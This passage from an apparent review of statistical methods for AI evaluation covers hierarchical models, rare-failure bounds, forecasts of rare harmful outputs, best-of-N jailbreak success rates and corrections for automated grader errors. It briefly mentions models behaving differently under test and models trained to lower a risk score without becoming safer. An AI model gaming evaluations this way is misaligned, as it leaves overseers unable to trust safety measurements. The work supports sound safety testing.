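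Passing these checks means only that the software has found the posterior of the model the evaluator wrote down. Predictive checks test whether that model describes the data well. In a prior predictive check, the evaluator simulates results from the priors alone and looks for absurd ones, such as nearly every simulated family always succeeding or always failing. In a posterior predictive check, the evaluator simulates new results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. With the concentration fixed at 20, a simulated rerun of the tenth family would produce 100 successes out of 100 only about once in 7,000 tries, so the check would expose the bad assumption.

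### Evidence from AISI and NIST

Luettgau and colleagues tried HiBayES on three sets of results. In the simplest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% for reasoning (83–85%). Pooling all the questions would give an overall score of about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is about 65%, midway between the two domains, as a plain average of the domain scores would be.

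They also warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than the hierarchical intervals and could make readers overconfident, but this compares standard errors with 95% intervals. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives 95% intervals of 44–50% for coding and 83–85% for reasoning, practically the same as the hierarchical ones. Each domain had thousands of questions, so pooling had almost no effect.

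The hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests agreed again in a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, with GPT-4o ahead on the same two. Luettgau and colleagues add a rule that two models are equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies wholly inside the wider one. This seems unsafe on small samples. A model that succeeds in 2 of 4 attempts has an interval of about 15% to 85%, so it would count as equivalent to nearly any well-tested model of middling ability.

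The strongest evidence for HiBayES comes from GAIA, a benchmark in which models use tools to complete multi-step tasks. Four models attempted its 165 tasks repeatedly, producing 11,650 results. About 80% of these came from o1 and o3-mini, which ran at several levels of reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before answering). On most tasks, models either always succeeded or always failed. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly because it predicts more intermediate scores. Luettgau and colleagues fitted a Beta-binomial version that lets success rates vary more from task to task, and it scored better on WAIC, an estimate of how well a statistical model predicts new data.

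They take its better performance against a third model, which left out reasoning effort, as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the third model was also an ordinary binomial model, so the comparison changes two things at once. The fitted effects are better evidence. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones.

Keller and colleagues, at NIST, tested 22 models on three public benchmarks and also ran simulations. For generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on new questions of the same kind, the mixed model gave point estimates similar to those of simpler methods, with narrower intervals. They say the extra precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so there was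 no clear evidence that the model with the higher benchmark score would also do better on new questions.

The mixed model also splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical fallacies. On the tables task, they were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. Adding questions would therefore make the tables score more precise, while repeating the existing questions would help more on the fallacies task.

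For agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, the split between chance in execution and differences between tasks can matter more than the average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two by dividing results into scenarios, instances of each scenario, and repeated samples. They apply this to the average success rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the chance that all k do. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half its tasks and never on the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%. Given five attempts at each task, the first agent still completes only half of them, but the second completes 97% at least once, so an attacker who can keep trying would much prefer the second.

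### The cluster bootstrap as an alternative

The cluster bootstrap also allows for related results within groups, as the clustered standard error does, without assuming any distribution for the groups. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, but it draws whole groups instead of single results and keeps all the results in each.

Confidence intervals from resampling depend on what counts as a group. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, six comparisons shared each set of background papers. Resampling the sets instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% without changing the models' ranking. The choice had a much larger effect in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), where seven people judged 20 pairs of stories in each of 18 conditions. Resampling story pairs gave a clear preference in 10 conditions, but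 a mixed model that allowed for both pairs and judges gave one in only 5. *SameFact* (2026), a safety benchmark, resamples matched pairs of safe and unsafe cases, then repeats the analysis with the 43 families of templates behind them, which is a sensible precaution when it's unclear which grouping matters.

The cluster bootstrap is very crude when there are few groups. With the two HiBayES domains, it could produce only three averages: 47% if it drew coding twice, 65% if it drew each domain once, and 84% if it drew reasoning twice.

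*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares four methods: naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap of single items, the cluster bootstrap, and hierarchical Bayesian models. It tests them on question-and-answer benchmarks, and on an agentic benchmark with varying amounts of data. Methods that ignored how the data were grouped gave biased estimates, which could make models appear to differ when they didn't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the groups, but its point estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's.

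Stable estimates are useful when each attempt is expensive, but they aren't necessarily accurate. A very strong prior would give nearly the same estimate at every sample size, whether or not it was right. The fourfold figure therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing information between groups and how much from the priors. A mixed model fitted without priors would have helped separate the two effects, but it wasn't among the four methods.

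### Grouping prompts by meaning

Evaluators don't always know the groups in advance. *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) studies prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker writes input that makes a model produce harmful or unwanted output. Lists of attack prompts often contain many versions of one idea, so a model that happens to resist that idea looks safer than it is.

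Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar prompts. It treats the number of groups as unknown, with a prior expectation of roughly half as many groups as prompts. All prompts in a group share one probability of a successful attack, which is estimated from repeated runs of each prompt. Each group's probability has its own uniform prior, with no shared distribution estimated across groups. Although Llewellyn and colleagues call the model hierarchical, it pools prompts completely within a group and doesn't pool between groups. Its benefit must come from counting similar prompts properly and allowing for random output.

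They used it to compare Transformers, the usual design for language models, with a newer design called Mamba. For a fair comparison, they matched models by training data or by mathematical ability. Accounting for variation in the output made some findings less definite, but notable differences in vulnerability to some attacks remained. The less definite findings are an improvement if the earlier certainty came from treating a chance result in one run as a fixed property of the model.

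### How much of the gain comes from priors

Partial pooling doesn't require a Bayesian fit. Evaluators can estimate the shared mean and the spread between groups by maximum likelihood and still get an estimate with a standard error for each group. Much of the benefit of hierarchical models therefore comes from modelling the groups, whichever way evaluators fit the model.

The Bayesian fit also accounts for uncertainty about the spread itself. In the example with nine families and three possible concentrations, maximum likelihood would choose a concentration of 20. The ninth family's estimate would then be 42%, with a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. The Bayesian fit averages over all three concentrations and gives 40%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The estimate hardly changes, but maximum likelihood understates the standard deviation by about a fifth. Approximate corrections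 for this exist, and with dozens of groups the difference would usually be small.

With few groups, maximum likelihood can fail more seriously. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts in one domain and 5 of 10 in another. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the spread between the true rates is zero. The fit then treats all 20 attempts as having the same success rate, although two domains are too few to establish that domains don't differ. A Bayesian fit puts a prior on the spread, which allows for a range of values. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies on the automated marking of short answers, refits its most complex mixed model in Bayesian form to avoid this kind of overconfidence.

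Priors can also determine the conclusion. Longjohn and colleagues simulated two models on three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B was better by 2.5 percentage points on the 200-question task and equal to model A on the others. A bootstrap interval for A's average score minus B's ran from −5.9 to 1.0 points, so it did not show which model was better. The Bayesian interval ran from −2.1 to −0.3 points and correctly showed that B was better.

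But the priors carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task for each model, and they centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so they favoured B before the simulated test began. With equal priors of the same strength for both models, the interval would run from about −1.0 to 0.8 points and wouldn't show which model was better. With the two priors swapped, it would run from about 0.2 to 2 points and would wrongly favour A. The simulation clearly shows that an accurate prior helps, but it's weak evidence for hierarchical modelling, because priors this tight leave the data almost no influence over the shared distribution.

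### Priors built from earlier evaluations

Longjohn and colleagues chose their priors by hand. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that evaluators could instead use the posterior from each evaluation as the prior for the next. How well this works depends on how much weight evaluators give to old results.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, gave them very little. They entered a competition to predict how an AI system would do on a new benchmark from at most 31 of its results. They calculated a prior mean from 17.7 million earlier responses and fixed the concentration at 2, so that all this history counted for two observations:

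prediction = (2 × prior mean + successes) / (2 + results seen)

After 31 results, the prior has 2/33, or about 6%, of the weight. Changing the prior mean from 10% to 90% would then move the prediction by less than 5 percentage points.

They tested variations on 79 pairings of a system with a benchmark, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. Averaged over different amounts of data, the score was 0.200 with a concentration of 2 and 0.229 with a concentration of 32, so relying heavily on earlier results made predictions worse. A prior mean of 50% did slightly better than the mean taken from earlier evaluations. With a concentration of 2, that gives the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), so using the 17.7 million earlier responses did not improve predictions on average.

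This result is not decisive evidence against such priors. For 46 of the 79 pairings, Ergun and colleagues lacked enough relevant history for the particular system and used a general average of about 51%, which is nearly the uniform prior. They also tuned their method on the same pairings and didn't check the coverage of its intervals. Results from an earlier version of the same model on the same test would probably be a better guide than results from other benchmarks. Even so, it seems wise to give old results a low weight at first and raise it only after they have predicted new ones well.

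### Few groups, and groups that don't belong together

When there are only a few groups, the prior on the spread between them can strongly affect how far their estimates shrink toward each other. For its two domains, HiBayES used a prior that puts 95% of the probability on a standard deviation below about 0.2 on the logit scale. The observed scores of 47% and 84% are about 1.8 apart on that scale, so the prior was far too narrow. It distorted the estimates little because each domain had more than a thousand questions.

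With ten attempts per domain, the same prior could hide a serious risk. Suppose a model succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts in one domain and 1 of 10 in the other. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the two estimates would be about 54% and 46%. If it were 0.1, they would be 51% and 49%. The model would appear to have middling ability in both domains, even though it succeeded in nearly every attempt in one of them. An evaluator with so few groups should repeat the fit with a much wider prior on the standard deviation and report both sets of estimates.

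More groups make the spread easier to estimate, but partial pooling also assumes that the evaluator has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect a higher rate in one group than in another. Ten families of hacking tasks may meet that condition, but a mixture of hacking, virology and persuasion tests probably doesn't, because a developer may have trained a model heavily on one subject or filtered another out of its training data.

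Suppose the ninth family, with 4 successes in 4 attempts, was a virology test, and the evaluator is worried about success rates above 50%. With a uniform prior and no other data, the probability that the rate is above 50% is 97%. Pooling the result with the hacking families at a concentration of 20 lowers that probability to 20%. A developer who thought missing a rate above 50% was as bad as a false alarm would add safeguards at 97% and release the model without them at 20%. Four attempts are little evidence, so some caution about the 97% is fair. But the 20% depends entirely on the assumption that failure at hacking is a good predictor of failure at virology, which is doubtful.

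Evaluators can limit the errors that pooling introduces by pooling only within a domain, or by using a shared distribution with heavier tails, which pulls extreme groups less strongly toward the average. They can also report each domain's estimate with and without pooling, and the probability that at least one domain is over its threshold, since an overall average can look safe while one domain is well above its threshold. If the pooled and unpooled estimates disagree, the remaining budget is best spent on more attempts in the domain that stands out. If the model also succeeded in 20 further attempts at the virology tasks, the probability of a rate above 50% would be about 99%, even if the concentration remained at 20.

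## Rare failures, and tests that find none

Many safety tests find no failures. An evaluator can still calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but not with the bell-curve formula, which gives an interval of zero width for these tests.

### The rule of three

If each run fails with probability θ, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

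(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small θ, ln(1 − θ) is about −θ. For 20 clean tests, the exact limit is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%, but for 100 or more the two are nearly equal. The limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% on the upper side. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts only 2.5% on that side, so its upper end is about 3.7/n.

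After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a model needs to be much better than that to pass. A model with a true rate of one in ten million would still fail at least once in three million tests about 26% of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would then need about 4.7 million tests in total.

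Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US aviation rule that failures which prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying non-stop for about 340 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued on similar grounds that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They also rejected the popular workaround of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. Multiplying assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take as much testing as establishing the low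 failure rate directly.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft. A large developer can afford to run three million short prompts, but probably not three million tasks that each take an agent several hours.

### Priors when there are no failures

With a uniform prior, 1,000 tests without a failure give the posterior Beta(1, 1001), whose 95% upper limit is about 0.30%, practically the same as the rule of three gives. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also common and puts more probability near 0% and 100%. It is appealing because it gives equivalent answers whether one works with probabilities or log-odds. With this prior, the same 1,000 tests give an upper limit of about 0.19%, and the posterior mean is 0.05% instead of 0.10%.

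When the data include plenty of failures, more testing makes the choice between these priors unimportant. When there are no failures, doubling the number of tests roughly halves both upper limits, so the uniform prior's limit stays about 1.6 times the Jeffreys prior's. The disagreement is larger for very low rates. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the true rate is below one in a million is 0.1% with the uniform prior and 3.6% with the Jeffreys prior, a 36-fold difference between two priors that statisticians often call uninformative.

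Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, does not require the assessor to choose a complete prior. The assessor states a few defensible beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the worst result. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how Strigini and Povyakalo applied the method to a system with strong prior evidence of reliability and n runs without failure, to find the lowest probability, over all permitted priors, that the next m runs would also succeed. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives such worst-case probabilities for other sets of priors.

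Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model's failure rate is at most one in a million. The only belief they will commit to is a 90% probability that the rate is no higher than one in ten million. The worst prior that fits this belief puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in ten million and the other 10% just above one in a million. Putting that 10% at a much higher rate would be less damaging, because a clean test would soon make such a rate implausible. After n clean tests:

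P(rate is at most one in a million) = 0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁷)^n / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁷)^n + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n]

A thousand clean tests raise this probability from 90% to 90.01%. Reaching 95% takes about 830,000 clean tests, which is well below three million but still a large number. If the evaluator were only 50% sure at the start, reaching 95% would take about 3.3 million. Nearly all the confidence after a small test therefore comes from the initial belief. For conventional software, an assessor can support that belief with evidence about the design and how engineers checked it. It is much less clear what would justify 90% confidence in such a low failure rate for a neural network, which nobody designed line by line.

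### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures can still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that prompt shows the harmful behaviour. Two prompts may both get a safe answer when the evaluator tries each once, even if one gets a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

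The aim is to forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt among, say, 100,000 from a test of only 1,000. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect such a line for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to rarer prompts.

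Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. Between those two levels, −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If the line continues, −ln p halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore 10% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 32% for the riskiest in 100,000, although hardly any prompts in the test were above 1%. The slope is uncertain because it is fitted to only ten points. If the score rose 30% more slowly or more quickly than the fitted line, the figure for 100,000 prompts would be 17% or 47%.

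Jones and colleagues tested the straight-line method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using Claude models and up to 100,000 generated prompts per topic. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and the straight-line method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

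Those results are for the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But this experiment used at most 10,000 prompts, and it covered elicitation probabilities high enough to show up in a few hundred samples. Errors of several orders of magnitude are much less likely at those probabilities.

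Each forecast is based on ten data points and has no error bars. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that users don't adapt to the model's answers.

### How later work improves and limits the forecasts

The method needs elicitation probabilities, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of responses to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and give each one a weight that corrects for the change:

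estimate = average of [P(response under the real model) / P(response under the unsafe version)] × [1 if harmful, 0 if not]

If the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples will probably contain none. The unsafe version, if it gives one 10% of the time, will produce about 50 in 500 samples. Weighting those 50 by an average of 1/1,000 each gives an estimate of 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and matched its estimates. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models unless the developer cooperates.

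They then used these estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen prompts, and the forecasts fitted well. But the test was fairly easy. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so most of the unseen prompts were new versions of questions already in the sample, and the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the sample.

The straight-line method can be less accurate on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

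Their analysis separates random noise, which affects every model in the same way apart from its scale, from two errors that depend on the model. The forecast can be too high or too low if the line bends in the tail, and it will tend to be too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an especially risky kind. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a million uses would include about 100. If the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones, no method of fitting the line can correct for this.

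Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model by fine-tuning it until the forecast from a small sample matches the worst results in a large one. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

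Evaluators can also estimate the shape of the tail from the data instead of assuming it, but this takes a great many prompts. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the tail index, a number that describes how slowly extreme scores become rarer. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, and the sample had passed a standard test of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 31,000 prompts per condition when the analysis uses the top 5% of scores. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the shape in advance, but their forecasts will be wrong wherever the real tail has a different shape.

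### Users who search for failures

The figure of 3,000 failures in a million uses assumes that each use is like a random draw from the test prompts. But people who want a harmful answer retry, reword the request and share what works, so one success can lead to many more. At a failure rate of 0.3% per attempt, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is the same calculation as in the rule of three, where 0.3% is the failure rate at which 1,000 attempts have a 5% chance of producing no failures.

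Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to make a harmful answer more likely. For one question, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. A determined user needs to find only one such rewording, so an average over the test prompts is a poor guide to that user's chances of getting a harmful answer.

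The upper limit on the failure rate also rises when the tests are related. If 1,000 tests that found no failures are rewordings of only 20 ideas, the limit could be as high as 14% instead of 0.3%. If the model behaves differently when it is being tested, the limit applies only to its behaviour under test.

### Comparing attack success rates

Evaluators who simulate such users usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of these rates are meaningless because the rates measure different things. One study they examine reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The study used the best of 392 responses per request for the new attack, but only one response per request for the older attack.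 An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

As a simple baseline, they also asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of the original questions 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 attack methods reported a success rate of 88% for the best method on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the success of seemingly clever attacks may come from repeated attempts.

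Allowing every model the same number of attempts makes a comparison fair, but the ranking can still depend on the number chosen. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each request's success probability per attempt as a draw from a Beta(α, β) distribution. For large N, the share of requests that resist all N attempts is then approximately:

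[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The important quantity is α, which is small when most requests have almost no chance of success. Suppose model A's success probabilities follow Beta(0.05, 0.95) and model B's follow Beta(0.5, 24.5). With one attempt per request, attackers succeed on 5% of requests against A and 2% against B, so B looks safer. With 100 attempts per request, they succeed on about 23% against A and 56% against B, because A fails often on a few requests and almost never on the rest, while B has a small chance of failing on most requests.

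Angell and colleagues found a reversal like this in real models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew few samples per question, but to more questions when they drew over 1,000. After 10,000 samples per question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. When each model answered each question once with randomness switched off, it gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of them. Evaluators should therefore report the share of questions with at least one harmful answer at several sample counts, or publish the result of each sample so that others can calculate it.

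The choice of requests matters as much as the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts on which models "failed" between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack. Some prompts were innocuous, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts in the political activities category and clearly would not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. More prompts like these would narrow the interval around the success rate but would not make the rate a better measure of safety.

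## Errors made by automated graders

Evaluators now usually have another language model mark each response as harmful or harmless, because having people read them all is too slow and expensive. The observed rate of harmful responses then depends on the grader's mistakes as well as the tested model's behaviour. Researchers often don't measure those mistakes. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys research on how well language models signal doubt about their own answers. Of the 61 papers that used automated grading, only 14 compared the grades with human judgements.

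### Correcting the observed rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmless. If the true rate of harmful responses is θ, then on average:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the harmful responses that the grader catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the correction:

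θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

Suppose a grader marks 80 of 1,000 responses as harmful, an observed rate of 8%. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.03/0.85, or 3.5%, and about 48 of the 80 flagged responses are false alarms. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by about 27 to 1, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. If the specificity is 0.93 instead, the corrected rate falls to 1.2%. At 0.92, false alarms would account for the whole 8%, and at anything lower the formula gives a negative rate. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80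 only raises the original estimate from 3.5% to 4.0%.

If a grader flags 90% of harmful responses and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones, the raw score overstates the rate of harm when the true rate is below one-third and understates it when the true rate is above one-third.

### Uncertainty about the grader

Evaluators estimate both error rates from a sample that people have also labelled. Suppose the sample has 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, and the grader gets 90 and 95 of them right. Lee and colleagues give this standard error for the corrected rate:

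SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ) / (sens + spec − 1)

Here p is the observed rate among n machine-graded responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the human-labelled sample. In the example the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and 86% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. An evaluator who ignored the grader's errors would report a Wilson interval of 6.5% to 9.8%, which excludes the corrected estimate of 3.5%.

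Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give an interval that extends below zero, so Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, much as a uniform prior does, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. Their 95% interval for the example is 0% to 8.1%.

A Bayesian calculation puts a distribution on the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. With uniform priors, the human labels give Beta(91, 11) for the sensitivity and Beta(96, 6) for the specificity. The joint posterior weights each combination of the three by how well it predicts 80 flags in 1,000 responses. It gives little weight to a false-alarm rate well above 8%, because false alarms alone would then produce too many flags. The 95% credible interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 7.5%.

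Increasing the number of machine-graded responses from 1,000 to 100,000 would reduce the standard error only from 2.7 to 2.5 points. It would fall to 1.3 points with 1,000 human-labelled harmless responses instead of 100. For a fixed number of human labels, Lee and colleagues' allocation rule gives about eight harmless responses for each harmful one in this example.

Resampling can also include uncertainty about the grader's error rates in the final interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review items were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94. The analysis resampled the reviewed papers 10,000 times, each time drawing both error rates from binomial distributions centred on the observed values and then applying the correction. This method works here, but like the ordinary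 bootstrap, it would show no uncertainty for a grader that made no errors in the labelled sample. Drawing the error rates from a Beta posterior avoids this problem.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses Beta posteriors differently, to calculate a 75% credible interval for each error rate. It then finds the maximum-likelihood failure rate with both error rates confined to those intervals. This introduces some bias but reduces variance. The reported mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. With separate error rates for responses that the grader was more or less confident about, it was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest with few human labels. The method still produces only a point estimate of the failure rate, which needs its own interval.

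There is strong evidence for correcting the raw score, because confidence intervals around the corrected score contain the true value much more reliably. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 graded responses and 200 human labels. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of grading error cancelled. The corrected 95% intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at all the true rates simulated. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' responses, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for six models.

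### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = mean machine grade on the large set + mean of (human label − machine grade) on the labelled set

Suppose an automated grader marks 8% of a large set of responses as harmful. People label 200 of those responses, chosen at random, and find 7 harmful, while the grader marks 16 of the same 200 as harmful. The grader's rate on the sample is 4.5 percentage points too high, so the evaluator lowers the estimate for the large set from 8% to 3.5%.

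Using the machine grades narrows the interval only if the differences between human and machine labels vary less than the human labels do, by enough to outweigh the sampling error in the large set. They often don't when harm is rare. In the example, the grader is wrong on about 5% of responses, while only 3.5% are harmful.

A tuned version, known as PPI++, lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the grader:

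estimate = mean human label + λ × (mean machine grade on the large set − mean machine grade on the labelled set)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance-minimising λ, which is about 0.33 in the example. The table uses the paper's variance formulas with 200 random human labels, 1,000 further machine grades, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

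| Method | Standard error, true rate 3.5% | Standard error, true rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points | 3.5 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

At a true rate of 50%, every method that uses the grader does better than the human labels alone. At 3.5%, only the tuned version does, and its advantage is equivalent to about 77 extra human labels. Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own correction. By their criterion, if sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction does better than human labels alone only for true rates between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited machine grading. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to meet the criterion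 at any true rate.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, using human labels for a random tenth of the comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals around the raw score had 0% coverage for some combinations of grader and models. The tuned method had close to 90% coverage with intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for the sensitivity and specificity correction. Each labelled set had only 40 to 50 comparisons, but the usual formula would give an interval about 25 points wide from those labels alone. The graders in this test were weak and seem to have added little, if anything.

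One advantage of the older sensitivity and specificity correction is that its human labels can come from a dataset with a different rate of harm, provided that the grader's error rates are the same. Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for a random sample of the responses under study. Suppose the evaluator tests a second model whose true rate is 20%, and the grader marks 22% of its responses as harmful. The sensitivity and specificity correction recovers 20%, but subtracting the first model's 4.5 points gives 17.5%.

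### AISI's framework for grader bias

A grader may be stricter with one model than another, or prefer long answers. AISI researchers Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, measure such differences with the same kind of regression as HiBayES. Most of their examples use scores from 1 to 10, but for harmful-or-harmless grades the equation would be:

logit(probability of a harmful grade) = μ + grader + model + item + (grader × model) + (grader × item)

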